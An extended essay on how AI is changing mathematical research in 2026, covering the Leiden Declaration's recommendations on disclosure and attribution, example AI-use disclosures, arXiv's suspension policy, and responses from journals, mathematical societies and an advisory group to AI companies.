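The sphere-packing project in the table is an example of AI disrupting recognition. Sidharth Hariharan, then an exchange student, began it with Maryna Viazovska in early 2024 to formalize her theorem. Most of the team members were early in their careers. They wrote a detailed plan for the formal proof, opened the work to volunteers in July 2025 and accepted AI-generated contributions. Math Inc. contributed in November, stopped communicating, and then secretly finished the proof with its own AI agent. One mathematician called this a "drive-by proving", and Avigad recalls Hariharan arriving at his office door "looking pale".

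The team feared that a press release would credit AI with nearly two years of their planning, and that nobody would want to tidy up the code once Math Inc. had declared the project finished. After prominent members of the Lean community stepped in, the company agreed to credit the team properly and help improve the code. *this years nasem meeting*, a post in Harris's newsletter Silicon Reckoner, quotes a much more pessimistic forecast, in which rival companies' agents complete every open project so quickly that people can no longer contribute to any. This one project, which ended reasonably well, is weak evidence for that forecast.

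Avigad concludes that mathematicians should "own" the technology instead of fighting it, by which he means using it and shaping it for their own purposes while still teaching students the core intuitions of the subject. He directs an institute that exists to promote these tools, and concedes that he may be complicit in the disruption. The International Council for Industrial and Applied Mathematics took a similar position in a September 2026 statement. It favours active engagement over resistance or uncritical acceptance, and argues that AI systems themselves need mathematics for verification, error control and measuring uncertainty.

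If departments follow this advice, they will hire more people who work with AI. That alone would not confirm the Leiden Declaration's concern that the profession will reward AI use "for its own sake", because a department might have good reasons to want someone who can check AI-generated proofs.

The US National Science Foundation launched Avigad's institute in the autumn of 2025, in what he describes as a year of serious budget constraints. This shows that a funder gave AI some priority when money was short, but not that another branch of mathematics lost funding. In *Lessons from Chess*, Leykekhman (2026) expects pure mathematics to lose out. He argues that pure mathematicians have justified their funding with papers, theorems and citations, which almost anybody can now produce with AI. He sees no present danger to applied mathematics, because real-world models can always become more complicated.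 Avigad is more pessimistic about teaching. He notes that universities employ many mathematicians to teach engineering and business students, and that engineering and business departments may stop asking for courses whose homework AI can do.

Leykekhman also reports that Dartmouth is not accepting applications to its graduate programme in mathematics for 2027–28. He gives no reason for the decision, so it should not be attributed to AI. He expects the AI companies to lose interest in mathematics very soon, as IBM lost interest in chess, dismantling Deep Blue after it beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. If the companies do lose interest, their influence on which problems mathematicians choose would fade, but universities and funders would still be asking why they should pay for pure mathematics.

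Gowers thinks the declaration's worries about incentives are genuine but sees no point in hoping the present system will survive unchanged. He says it "copiously rewards a few people", including himself, and often neglects those whose less visible work keeps the subject going.

Researchers could start by counting how many job advertisements and calls for grant proposals ask for experience with AI each year. To test whether hiring committees reward AI use for its own sake, they could send committees matched, fictitious applications with equally good theorems, only some of which mention AI help. Some committees may still mark candidates down for using AI, so the results could show a bias in either direction.

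### Access and refusal

The best public models are cheap to use for everyday research. Running GPT-6 Astra on all ten of First Proof's October problems cost $36, whereas OpenAI's Navier–Stokes effort cost several million dollars. A mathematician with an ordinary salary can therefore afford AI help with a lemma but not an AI attempt on a Millennium problem.

However, AI subscriptions are not cheap for everyone. Many of the early-career researchers in the autumn poll paid for theirs themselves, and the same subscription price takes a much larger share of a salary in a poorer country. The poll was mostly American, so it gives little idea of the burden elsewhere. Gowers is unconcerned about much of the disruption to hiring and funding, but he says that the disadvantage to people without good language models is "certainly" something to worry about.

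Access to the companies' unreleased models is not for sale and depends on personal connections. Gowers discloses that OpenAI has given him early access to some models, typically a few days before release, and free use of its Pro models afterwards, though it has never paid him. Tao has collaborated with the AI industry in various ways, which made him ineligible to sign a letter from 42 mathematicians in the Royal Society warning its president about the speed of AI development. Tao supported the letter, as he explains in his introduction to Green (2026), in *Open letter from Fellows of the Royal Society on AI existential risk*. The people who know most about AI in mathematics thus often have unusually good access to it, and their experience may not be typical.

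AI can also help people with little standing in the profession. *AI is transforming mathematics. Will it conquer the field?* (Castelvecchi, 2026) describes how Kevin Barreto, then an undergraduate, solved Erdős problems with a collaborator and a general-purpose chatbot. Few undergraduates could have done this five years earlier. But equal access does not bring equal benefits. In *Large Language Models in Math*, Pixton (2026) reports using language models fairly often but expects their value to vary greatly between people and types of problem. Someone in a field where models help little may lose almost nothing by not having access to them.

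Some mathematicians refuse to use AI on principle. Silicon Reckoner's *News, rumors, gossip* mentions Max Weinreich, who has argued for total opposition to AI in mathematics, and Tasmin Chu, a Caltech graduate student who wants a moratorium on asking language models to prove new theorems. Weinreich was about to move to Baruch College in New York, so refusal has not kept everyone out of academic jobs. Chu has more at stake because she has yet to enter the job market and may have to compete with people who use AI to write papers in half the time.

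A funder could quite easily measure how much lacking access to AI sets mathematicians back. If it had more applicants than subscriptions, it could allocate the subscriptions by lottery and compare the winners' work with the losers' a year later, by career stage and country. The disadvantage of refusing to use AI is harder to measure, because researchers can't randomly assign people's convictions. The closest substitute would be to compare refusers with colleagues in the same field whose records were similar before 2025, and see who still has a job in mathematics five years later.

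## The practices the declaration asks for

The Leiden Declaration's working group recommended changes even though nobody has yet measured how much AI shifts careers or the choice of problems. About half of its 23 recommendations concern research integrity. People could follow many of them immediately, for example by adding a section to a paper, but the working group left much of the detail to whoever adopts them.

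### What authors should do

The Leiden Declaration asks authors to include a "Tool and computational resource disclosure" in their papers, covering language models, machine-learning systems, proof assistants and other mathematical software. This addresses the concern about undisclosed AI use and helps referees, who can look harder at the parts a model wrote. However, the request is very broad, since taken literally it applies to a program that multiplied out one polynomial. It is also rather vague, since an author could satisfy it without saying which lemma a model proved. The Association for Computing Machinery decided against asking for disclosure of every use. Its policy, which SIGCSE TS's *Policies on Generative AI, LLMs, and Related Tools* quotes, sets expectations for responsible use instead.

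Authors also keep sole responsibility for the correctness of their arguments and citations. The working group proposes no way to test this, and authors can easily write a sentence accepting responsibility. In *Use of AI in mathematical research*, Etingof (2026) gives young mathematicians a stricter rule. They should understand every detail of any AI output they use, rewrite it in their own way, and be able to explain anything in the paper on the spot. A supervisor or seminar audience can test this last requirement in minutes.

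Under the recommendation on attribution, authors should actively look for the sources behind a result and credit them, because automated tools are known to be bad at attributing ideas. If they cannot do this satisfactorily, they should say so in the paper. Etingof, who teaches at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), advises authors to ask the model which sources it used, to ask several times for the most closely related papers, and then to look up each one independently. They should also check what the cited paper says, because a model that cannot get past a journal's paywall may guess the contents from the abstract. Neither he nor the working group says when an author may stop looking, so an author could make the same disclosure after searching for ten minutes or a week.

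To make refereeing easier, the Leiden Declaration asks for precise and complete references, and for formal proofs "where feasible and appropriate". A precise reference gives a theorem's number, not just the title of a 400-page book, so a referee can quickly check whether the theorem's conditions hold. Feasibility is harder to judge, but Andrew Sutherland, who contributed to Etingof's guide, says it largely depends on whether Mathlib covers the topic, so meeting the request takes far more work in some fields than in others.

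### Referees, journals and societies

Referees should follow the publisher's rules. Where those rules allow AI, referees should be open about how they used it and take responsibility for any significant recommendation. The working group doesn't specify whether they should tell the editor, the authors or both. It also doesn't mention confidentiality, although a referee who pastes an unpublished manuscript into a chatbot may be giving it to a company. Etingof says that nobody should upload non-public material without the owner's permission, which would cover this case.

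The recommendations for societies, which would reach journals through the policies that societies help to write, are more ambitious:

| Recommendation | Main concern | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Human descriptions of central arguments that came from automated tools | Unreliable proofs | How much of a long proof is central |
| Formal verification when appropriate | Unreliable proofs | Who decides when it is appropriate |
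| Cross-checks between theory and computation | Unreliable proofs | What to do when there is nothing to compute |
| External review before submission | Unreliable proofs and overloaded referees | Who does the reviewing and who pays |
| Peer-reviewed outlets, with press releases only in support | Missing credit and undisclosed methods | Whether a company may announce a result first |
| Consent before training on authors' work | Missing credit | What happens to papers already online |
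| Public laboratories independent of industry | Research bias | Whether they could afford competitive systems |

The first four practices are only examples of what a policy on rigour "might" include, and none of them suits every paper. Cross-checking often takes the least work. For example, a program that tested the first few primes would have refuted the claim that p² − 1 is divisible by 24 for every prime p.

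External review is the most demanding practice because it requires more experts, whom journals already lack. For its 2026 meeting, the computer science conference STOC tried a possible substitute in its *Experimental Program*, which let authors get feedback before the deadline from a tool based on Google's Gemini model. Such feedback might satisfy the recommendation, which does not specify a human reviewer.

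A human-written description of the argument would help readers most, but a one-page summary may not be enough. In a comment included in Etingof's guide, the mathematician Paul Seidel says that whoever publishes an AI-generated proof should integrate its ideas into common knowledge through talks, emails and conversations, which posting it on arXiv does not do.

### A disclosure for an imagined paper

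Suppose that a mathematician called Moreau reduces a new theorem to a lemma she cannot prove, and that a language model then proves the lemma. The model's proof uses the trick that the hypothetical Lind published in 1998. In the spirit of the declaration, Moreau might write:

> I reduced Theorem 1 to Lemma 4 without using AI. On 12 October 2026 I gave GPT-6 Astra the statement of Lemma 4 and Sections 1 to 3 of my draft, and asked for a proof or a counterexample. I ran this prompt eight times. Two runs produced the argument in Section 4, three produced wrong proofs and three ended without a proof or a counterexample. I checked the argument and rewrote it. I wrote the formal statement of Lemma 4 in Lean, and Claude Opus 5.5 wrote the formal proof, which uses only the three standard axioms. The rest of the paper has no formal proof. GPT-6 Astra's output included no source for the substitution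 in equation (7). I searched two databases and asked two colleagues, one of whom recognised it from Lind (1998), which I cite. I found no source for the averaging step after equation (9) and do not know whether one exists. The Lean file and all eight transcripts accompany the paper. The runs cost $31.

Readers can check much of this. They can compile the Lean file, list its axioms and compare the formal statement with Lemma 4 as printed. A referee who has done so doesn't need to look for errors in the lemma and can spend the time on Moreau's reduction, which no program has checked. Readers can also check whether Lind's paper contains the substitution. They can see from the transcripts whether Moreau's draft already contained the main idea, in which case she deserves more credit than she claims. Anyone who knows a source for the averaging step can see that she is looking for one.

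The failed runs also help readers judge how reliable the model is. Two successes in eight runs suggest a success rate of about 25%, though this is only a rough estimate from so few runs. At that rate, a single run would fail 75% of the time, but the chance of all eight failing is only about 10% (0.75⁸). If Moreau had mentioned only a successful run, readers would probably have overestimated the model.

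Readers have to take her word for other statements, such as her claims that she found the reduction without AI and ran the prompt only eight times. They may also be unable to repeat the experiment if the company withdraws the model, because later models may have learned the lemma from her paper.

Many authors write much less. Huiberts, in *AI-assisted Proofs Come with Additional Responsibilities*, quotes the STOC 2027 template, which has blanks for the tool, a brief description of its use and the sections it affected, followed by an assurance that the authors verified everything. If Moreau used this template for her paper, it would direct readers to Section 4 but omit the failed runs and the unexplained averaging step, unless she added them elsewhere.

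Huiberts objects that such statements assign credit without describing a method. Mathematicians never needed a methods section, she writes, because they all worked in much the same way, by reading, thinking and talking at a whiteboard. Now that methods differ, she wants a methods section of about a page, with prompts, costs, success rates and raw transcripts. She would also like authors to ask the model where its ideas came from and report whether the answer was true. Often only the person who ran the model can supply this information.

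### Two real disclosures

Disclosures from autumn 2026 vary a great deal. *Randomized MST Certification beyond Cacti* (2026) names two AI systems that helped with checking, drafting and editing, but doesn't mention any specific part of the mathematics, though there may have been nothing more to report. *Minimum-Cost $k$-Arborescence Packing in $\tilde O(km+k^4 n)$ Time* (2026) goes step by step, crediting GPT-6 Astra with the approach behind a procedure in Section 4.4 and the author with the reduction in Section 6.1. A good disclosure can also credit other people. *Finding and Certifying Weighted Minimum Cuts with Cut Queries* (2026) traces one line of work to a conversation with Paweł Gawrychowski that took place before any AI was involved.

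Two disclosures concern much more famous problems. Khanna, Putterman and Song (2026), in *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree*, solved a problem that had been open for decades. A minimum spanning tree is the set of links with the smallest total weight that connects every point in a network, such as the least cable needed to join all the houses in a village. Their algorithm finds one without using randomness, in time proportional to the size of the network. They disclosed that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", namely GPT-6.2 Astra, "with minimal human intellectual intervention", and that their own part was to verify, simplify and clarify. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson quotes the disclosure in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026).

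The other problem is 3SUM, which asks whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero, as −5, 1 and 4 do. The textbook method takes about n² steps for n numbers, and many computer scientists had assumed that nobody could lower the exponent. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) refutes that assumption by lowering it to 1.9992. For a million numbers, this saves only about 1% of the steps, ignoring constant factors.

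Their abstract names Claude as the discoverer of the algorithm, and a section at the end explains how the discovery happened. An Anthropic employee was using an internal research model on open problems in cryptography. The model's task was to verify and improve some cryptographic constructions that rely on a related problem being hard. It instead found a fast algorithm for that problem, in a session that produced 16 million tokens with no human input. In September 2026 Anthropic shared the algorithm with the two authors under a confidentiality agreement and offered them compensation.

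Alman and Vassilevska Williams then say who contributed what. The algorithm in their Section 2 is essentially the one they received from Anthropic, with a new presentation and different parameters. They replaced a reduction that Anthropic had also supplied with known ones. The data structure in Section 4 is their own. They also list the theorems that Anthropic later verified in Lean, and the list doesn't include the data structure.

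Both groups are candid about who had the main idea. The 3SUM disclosure is more useful for judging the human contribution because it identifies sections. Its authors also disclose their relationship with the company whose model they describe, which goes further than the Leiden Declaration requires, since it doesn't ask for disclosure of payment offers or confidentiality agreements. They do not say in that section whether they accepted the compensation, or how many other problems the employee's model had failed to solve.

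The minimum spanning tree result used GPT-6.2 Astra, a public model, so other people can test it on similar problems. Outsiders cannot run the internal Anthropic model used for the other paper, and rewording that paper could not change this. Huiberts praises Alman and Vassilevska Williams for the information each of them gave outside the paper, but regrets that they did not include it.

### Time, esteem and enforcement

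A detailed disclosure takes little time if the author keeps notes along the way, but much more if they have to reconstruct months of chats afterwards. CTAN's *mathAIdisclose*, an add-on for the typesetting system LaTeX, can help with the writing. It links each statement about AI to a numbered lemma or theorem, and can collect the statements at the end. But it cannot speed up the search for sources, which is probably the slowest part. It is reasonable to ask authors to do this work, since the model has usually saved them time. If they skip the search, referees have to do it, or someone goes uncredited.

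Loss of esteem is a more serious obstacle to disclosure. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a journal accepts 60% of papers of a certain quality if they mention no AI, and 50% if they disclose it. If discovery leads to rejection, an author who hides AI use has a better chance of acceptance whenever the chance of discovery is below one in six, because 60% × 5/6 = 50%.

A harsher penalty would lower that threshold. Journals could also remove the motive to hide AI use by judging papers that disclose it no more severely than others. Etingof tells students they will have full credit for a paper's results even if AI helped with some of the proofs, but a hiring committee that wants to know what the student can do alone may disagree. A student with one modest lemma has more to fear from disclosure than Alman and Vassilevska Williams, who probably lost little by naming Claude in their abstract because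 their result was spectacular and both already had secure reputations in the field.

SODA 2027, a leading algorithms conference, had an AI disclosure rule but little enforcement. It received about 50% more submissions than expected. William Kretschmer, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, helped select the papers. In *On AI Disclosures*, Kretschmer (2026) writes that at least 12 of the 42 papers he had to review were poor and relied heavily on AI. Experts gave one of them good scores after reading its polished opening pages, without noticing that the later proofs had no substance. One submission's authors admitted that they had never read it and that they would use the referees' comments to train their paper-writing model.

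SODA required authors to disclose AI use. According to Kretschmer, the rule was vague, authors who broke it were rarely disciplined, and only a few of the well-meaning ones gave enough detail to be useful. He argues for compulsory, detailed disclosures. His sample of papers is small and comes from one conference, but it suggests that more detail will not help much unless editors also punish violations, since the extra work would otherwise fall on authors who were already honest.

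Machine-learning conferences have tried to close some of these gaps. ICLR lists common research tasks and indicates which uses of AI authors need to report, which is much clearer than a request to disclose all tools. AISTATS rejects any submission without a statement on AI use, and authors who used no AI must say so. Under the Leiden Declaration, authors can hide their AI use by not mentioning it. At AISTATS they would have to make a false statement, which is easier to punish than an omission but no easier to detect.

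The declaration has no penalties or complaints procedure. Its *About this website* page describes a site that records public support, displays endorsements and shares news, none of which involves checking signatories' papers. Enforcement will therefore depend on the rules of the journals, conferences and funders that adopt the declaration's practices.

### Sources inside a closed model

Even a conscientious author cannot look up what a commercial model learned in training. In September 2026 theHigherGeometer (2026), a user of the mathematicians' social network Mathstodon, quoted a statement from a paper whose third author was worried about this. An unfinished draft of the paper had been publicly available since January 2025 without his knowledge, and his understanding was that AI models had taken it in about 18 months later. A graduate student then sent him a 37-page AI-generated document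 on how the draft related to a seven-page AI paper. Such a comparison can identify shared ideas, but establishing whether a model was trained on the draft would require access to the training data.

The Leiden Declaration asks authors to state where attribution was not possible. This is honest, but it could easily become boilerplate, because nearly everyone who uses a commercial model could truthfully say that its sources are unknown. Moreau's statement is more useful because she names the step she could not trace and says where she looked.

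If one of the proposed public laboratories trained its own model, it could publish a searchable list of the training texts, so that an author could at least find out whether Lind's paper was among them. Releasing the model alone would not reveal its sources. The laboratory would also need a model good enough that mathematicians wanted to use it, and the working group gives no estimate of the cost.

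### Gowers on the journal system

Most of these practices would work without journals, because a preprint can include a disclosure and come with a Lean file. The Leiden Declaration nevertheless calls on societies to insist that results appear in peer-reviewed journals, proceedings or books. Gowers agrees with almost all of the recommendations for individuals but cannot support this one. Because mathematicians circulate their work almost entirely through arXiv, he thinks journals add only "a little extra mark of prestige". If a flood of AI-generated and AI-assisted papers made the journal system unsustainable, he would consider that a benefit.

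Gowers fears that mathematical traditions could die if nobody organises the literature well enough, but he expects the solution to be much more innovative than "clinging on to the peer-reviewed journal system". He is also less worried than the working group about exaggerated announcements, because plenty of people publicly correct them.

He is right about famous results. Thomas Bloom corrected OpenAI's claim about the ten Erdős problems without a journal's help, and specialists began analysing the Navier–Stokes proof as soon as it appeared. The working group partly allows for this when it says that press releases cannot replace "peer-review or community scrutiny", since public criticism by experts is surely a form of community scrutiny. But a minor paper doesn't attract that much attention. A journal at least asks somebody to read it, although Kretschmer's experience shows that the reader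 may not look beyond the polished presentation.

Editors can also refuse a paper that doesn't disclose its use of AI. arXiv could impose the same condition, so this is not a reason to keep journals in particular. But any system that replaces journals will need someone with the power to refuse papers, or disclosure will be voluntary.

### Bachman on culture and values

Bachman thinks the Leiden Declaration describes mathematicians' values well, but that its recommendations preserve the culture of mathematics more than those values. He expects attempts to keep that culture unchanged to fail, as they usually have when technology changed. His main evidence is the declaration's suggestion that its values "may be worth a delay in obtaining results", which he reads as putting human-centred norms ahead of the growth of knowledge. He would prefer mathematicians to develop new forms of recognition,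 new standards for publication and tenure, and new ways to evaluate results that are correct and important but not fully comprehensible.

One reply is that the primary goal of mathematics, as Harris describes it, is to expand human understanding. On that view, proving a theorem sooner doesn't achieve the goal until someone understands it, so a delay may be worthwhile. The sentence Bachman quotes is also narrower than he suggests. It comes from a recommendation that mathematicians, when choosing tools, consider whether a smaller or non-proprietary system would be good enough.

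The recommendations to disclose tools and supply formal proofs would change mathematical culture considerably if widely adopted, because mathematicians have not traditionally done either. Bachman's criticism applies better to the insistence on peer-reviewed outlets and on crediting only humans, since the working group mostly wants to keep existing customs there.

His hardest question is about proofs that no human can read. He imagines that the shortest proof of the Riemann hypothesis is 10 billion lines long, which would take more than 300 years to read at one line a second. He asks whether mathematicians should reject such a proof even if a computer has verified it, and if not, what role it should play. He wrote this in June 2026, and by November there was a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that was more than 250,000 pages long.

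The Leiden Declaration suggests that policies might require human descriptions of central arguments. Under such a policy, a journal could accept an enormous proof if a proof assistant had checked it and a person could explain how it works. The working group does not say what the journal should do if nobody can explain the proof.

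## What journals, arXiv, societies and AI companies have adopted

The Leiden Declaration's working group has no power over anybody, so its recommendations matter only if journals, preprint servers, societies and companies act on them. Several of these bodies acted in 2026, though some did so before the declaration or for reasons of their own:

| Date in 2026 | Body | What it did | Connection with the declaration |
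|---|---|---|---|
| 14 May | arXiv | Announced a one-year suspension for unchecked AI output | Earlier and independent |
| 2 June | International Mathematical Union | Endorsed the declaration | Direct |
| 18 June | Nature | Endorsed it in an editorial | Direct |
| 5 August | European Mathematical Society | Decided not to endorse it | Direct |
| 29 September | AGMAI, the advisory group | Told AI companies how to release results | Independent; OpenAI had asked for advice |
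| 6 October | OpenAI | Released 722 papers, citing the group's advice | Independent |
| 22–23 October | Harvard summit | Made recommendations on evaluating research, formal proof and work with industry | Separate initiative |
| 26 October | OpenAI | Let outside experts guide three releases | Response to academics' feedback |

### arXiv's one-year suspension

Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's computer science section, announced the server's penalty on 14 May, according to the blog Economist Writing Every Day. FlowingData (2026) quotes him explaining that arXiv's code of conduct already made every author fully responsible for everything in a paper, however it was generated. The penalty he clarified is a one-year ban for authors whose submission contains "incontrovertible evidence" that they did not check a language model's output. The reason given is that nothing else in such a paper can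 be trusted.

This standard of proof is deliberately high. Dietterich's examples are invented references and leftover chatbot remarks, such as an offer to revise a 200-word summary. According to the news aggregator Particle.news, a moderator must document the problem, the section chair must confirm it, and authors can appeal. arXiv uses a detection program to find suspect papers, and readers can report any it misses.

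Accounts differ on what happens after the one-year suspension. In May, Dietterich said that an author's later submissions must first be accepted at a reputable peer-reviewed venue, Research Information reports. In July, arXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, gave CERN Courier a milder account, in which suspended authors can ask for reinstatement and only some, depending on the offence, must submit peer-reviewed work. Restrictions typically end after three such papers.

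The difference matters in mathematics because refereeing is slow. Suppose, hypothetically, that a suspended author sends a paper to a journal immediately and another every six months, and that each takes a year to be accepted. The third acceptance arrives two years after the suspension began, and under Sigurðsson's version the author can then post to arXiv without waiting for a journal. Under Dietterich's wording, every later paper would still reach arXiv a year late. Gowers thinks journals add little except prestige, but arXiv relies on them here to vouch for authors it no longer trusts.

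arXiv typically holds all co-authors responsible, provided they agreed to be listed. If someone added a colleague's name without asking, Sigurðsson treats that as serious misconduct and would generally refer it to the institutions involved. When a member of a collaboration of thousands posts a bad paper, arXiv leaves the main punishment to the collaboration, though it may suspend that member as well.

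The rule addresses only a small part of the declaration's concerns, because it punishes only carelessness that a reader can prove in a few minutes. A false lemma in fluent prose isn't incontrovertible evidence of anything, since people write false lemmas too. A proof that borrows a trick without citing it has no telltale chatbot remark. The rule also doesn't penalize an author who checks the output thoroughly but conceals the AI's role.

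Research-integrity specialists welcomed the ban but warned that it might be impossible to enforce at scale, according to Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content 'welcome but unenforceable'* (2026). Zhao and colleagues' audit supports that warning. They estimated that about four in five invented references had got past arXiv's moderators before the penalty existed. Sigurðsson told CERN Courier that there are many possible tools. Testing and deploying them is difficult because they soon stop working as AI systems change and authors adapt. Still, the penalty may deter even people who are never caught, because losing arXiv for a year is a severe punishment for a mathematician and looking up 26 references takes only an afternoon.

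### Journals

Journals had begun to require human authorship before the Leiden Declaration included a clause on it. In January 2023, two months after the release of ChatGPT, Nature's editors announced that they would not accept a language model as an author and that researchers should document its use in the methods or acknowledgements. The Committee on Publication Ethics, whose guidance many publishers follow, took much the same position in February. Anthropic posted its invariant subspace paper itself, so Claude's byline did not need an editor's approval, but a journal with this rule would have had to refuse the byline.

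These rules suit laboratory science better than mathematics, where papers usually have no methods section. Nature's rule also concerns who wrote the text, so an editor can't use it to decide what to do with a lemma that a model proved and a person wrote up.

He and Bu found that most leading journals had a written policy on AI use, but hardly any papers disclosed using AI. A policy is therefore poor evidence of what authors do. Published yearly counts from each journal of rejections and corrections for undisclosed AI use would be much better evidence.

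Nature went further in its editorial of 18 June, which "wholeheartedly endorses both the declaration process and its conclusions", as quoted on the Leiden Declaration's *News* page. The editorial doesn't change what authors must submit, however, and Nature publishes very little mathematics.

The International Mathematical Union's best practices for mathematics journals predate ChatGPT. *Documents produced or endorsed by CoP*, a list of work by the union's Committee on Publishing, dates the current edition to 2021. The committee also helped to prepare recommendations against fraudulent publishing in 2025. The only document on the list that is mainly about AI is the Leiden Declaration, which leaves the detailed rules to others. A new edition of the best practices would be the obvious place for those rules. It could specify what to disclose, whether referees may use AI, and when an editor should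 ask for a formal proof.

Departments may change faster than journals. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) presents the conclusions of 32 mathematicians from universities, government and industry who met at Harvard for two days in October. They want universities to change their incentives because the relative value of different kinds of mathematical work is shifting quickly, and they suggest reviewing and hiring practices that departments could adopt at once. They also want formal proof to supplement existing practice, with subject experts guiding the formal libraries. They acknowledge that these changes may temporarily give faculty more work. They left publication, among other topics, for a future summit.

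### The International Mathematical Union

The International Mathematical Union (IMU) endorsed the Leiden Declaration on the day it appeared. In a circular to its national member bodies, *The IMU endorses the Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (Sorger, 2026), the secretary general says that the union's executive and publishing committees had followed the drafting closely.

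Sorger gave his reasons in an editorial in *IMU News 137* (Sorger, 2026). He was especially concerned that unequal access to tools and computing could create new inequalities between countries, institutions and even colleagues in one department, and that some areas could become fashionable simply because AI works well in them. He is more accommodating towards companies than parts of the declaration are. He thinks it unrealistic to expect every useful partnership with industry to be as open as academic work, and wants mathematicians who enter these partnerships to have support and understand the likely trade-offs.

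The endorsement came from the union's leaders. The union's highest body, the General Assembly, met in New York on 20 and 21 July, with 157 delegates from 66 countries. The International Mathematical Union's *Resolutions of the IMU General Assembly 2026* (2026) lists the 15 resolutions it passed, none of which concerns AI. Six express thanks, and most of the others deal with statutes, money, a new medal and the site of the next congress. In the resolution closest to the declaration's subject, the assembly asks members to support publishing, communication and access to conferences across borders in times of political tension.

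The assembly adopted no resolution about AI, so the endorsement was not backed by a vote of member countries, and the assembly gave its members nothing to carry out. The delegates did not reject the declaration, which had been public for only seven weeks. The list of adopted resolutions doesn't show whether anyone proposed one about AI.

AI was much more prominent at the International Congress of Mathematicians, which opened in Philadelphia two days later. Tao presented the declaration in a public lecture on 24 July. On 26 July Jim Portegies spoke about it on the International Mathematical Union's panel on research and publishing, where Lynn Heller spoke about fraudulent publishing. In *IMU News 138* (2026), the union's president and secretary general conclude that mathematicians should not dismiss the new tools or ignore the questions they raise about correctness, responsibility, access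 and autonomy.

### The European Mathematical Society and others

On 5 August the Executive Committee of the European Mathematical Society announced that it would not formally endorse the declaration. It noted that views varied widely among mathematicians and in its own discussions, that AI's role in mathematics is changing rapidly, and that the long-term effects are still emerging. It also thought the debate would benefit from more attention to the opportunities. The committee still called the declaration a valuable contribution and said its decision did not diminish the importance of the issues.

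In an undated notice on its website, the Edinburgh Mathematical Society welcomes the declaration as timely and important. The notice is headed "EMS", which is also the European Mathematical Society's abbreviation, so it could give the impression that the European society changed its mind.

The European committee gave balance and timing as its reasons for not endorsing the declaration, and it named no recommendation that it opposed. A month later, the society's statement on Navier–Stokes did much of what the declaration asks by crediting the strategy's human authors and objecting to the closed model. Refusing to endorse a text is therefore weak evidence that an organization disagrees with its principles, and an endorsement is also weak evidence of a plan to act on them.

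The Leiden Declaration's news page lists other supporters, including the Mexican, Turkish and Norwegian mathematical societies, the Rényi Institute, and Avigad's institute at Carnegie Mellon, which endorsed it on 24 July. The page lists the London Mathematical Society separately, among bodies that announced the declaration. It doesn't list the American Mathematical Society as a supporter, although that society published an article about the declaration in its Notices in September.

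### From AlphaProof to the advisory group

Companies have become much quicker to publish their proofs, but not their methods. Google DeepMind announced AlphaProof's olympiad results in July 2024 and published its methods in Nature in November 2025, almost 16 months later. OpenAI released a written proof and a Lean version the same day it announced its Navier–Stokes result in September 2026. Anyone could start checking the theorem, but OpenAI did not release the model that found it or most of the record of the model's work.

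On 6 August, after OpenAI published its ten summer results, Scientific American ran Howlett's article *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*. The Fields medallists' statement followed in September, and OpenAI responded by approaching several mathematicians about an external advisory board. With the company's agreement, the mathematicians set up an independent group instead and invited others to join.

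AGMAI's *Announcing the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists nine members, including Gowers, the physicist Edward Witten, Ravi Vakil (president of the American Mathematical Society) and Ulrike Tillmann (president of the International Mathematical Union from January 2027). The Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton hosts the group. Its members are unpaid, publish their recommendations and have no power over any company's decisions. Their first, urgent task was to advise OpenAI on how to release results from its new internal model. OpenAI said on 21 September, in *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, that the model had resolved more than 100 long-standing open problems.

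Hairer (2026), a Fields medallist and one of the nine, signed the September statement. In *Why I agreed to join AGMAI*, he writes that nine people can't represent the profession, that companies may ignore their advice, and that it would be naive not to expect companies to use whatever the group says as publicity. He joined anyway because he thought that mathematicians who refuse to explain how to do better can hardly complain afterwards, and that a refusal would let OpenAI portray them as out-of-touch Luddites.

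Jérôme Buzzi replied beneath the post that companies could easily have hired academics to help them meet academic standards if they had been at all interested. He thought mathematicians should focus on organising themselves. His objection is strong on citation, because the rules for citing earlier work are well known, but weaker on proofs that nobody understands, because the profession had no established way to release several hundred of them. Hairer wrote that the members themselves had not yet made up their minds about it.

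### What the group asked for

AGMAI published its recommendations on 29 September, after more than 600 mathematicians responded to its request for views. The group first asked companies to stop testing advanced problems on proprietary models that other scientists cannot use. The rest of its advice is for companies that continue this testing.

If a mathematician fully understands a result, the group wants the usual preprint, journal submission and talks. If nobody understands it, the group wants the company to search the literature for related ideas and cite whoever had them first, even if its model found them independently. The company should also have a model rewrite the proof as a normal paper, with a friendly introduction and precise theorems. The group wants companies to do this work themselves instead of leaving it to mathematicians. Companies should then fund efforts to understand the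 result by giving money to existing non-profit bodies, which would decide who receives it.

These requests are more specific than the declaration's on several points. The declaration calls for a disclosure section without specifying its contents, whereas the group asks for the model, the prompts, a summary of the reasoning, the time and the cost. The declaration calls for formal proofs where feasible, and the group adds that a company should state clearly how much of a paper it has formalized. The group also asks for a count of comparable problems that the model failed to solve, which the declaration does not request.

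OpenAI released its 722 papers a week later and said that it had drawn on the group's advice. The account by Leech and colleagues makes it possible to compare the two:

| What AGMAI asked for | OpenAI's release of 6 October |
|---|---|
| No tests of advanced problems on proprietary models | The results came from an unreleased model |
| Prompts and summarised reasoning for each result | Both for ten results only |
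| Time and cost of each result | An average of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing |
| Formal proofs as far as possible | Complete Lean proofs for 42% |
| The number of comparable problems the model failed to solve | About 4,000 attempted, results on 372 |
| A scholarly repository that no AI company controls | OpenAI's own repository on GitHub |

The number of attempts was the most useful of these disclosures. OpenAI had earlier announced a success rate of 45%, but 372 out of 4,000 is about 9%. The company counts 63% of the 372 as full solutions, which is roughly 234 problems, or less than 6% of the 4,000. The two announcements may have covered problems of different difficulty, but a reader who knew only the 45% figure would have greatly overestimated what the model could do with a list of major open problems.

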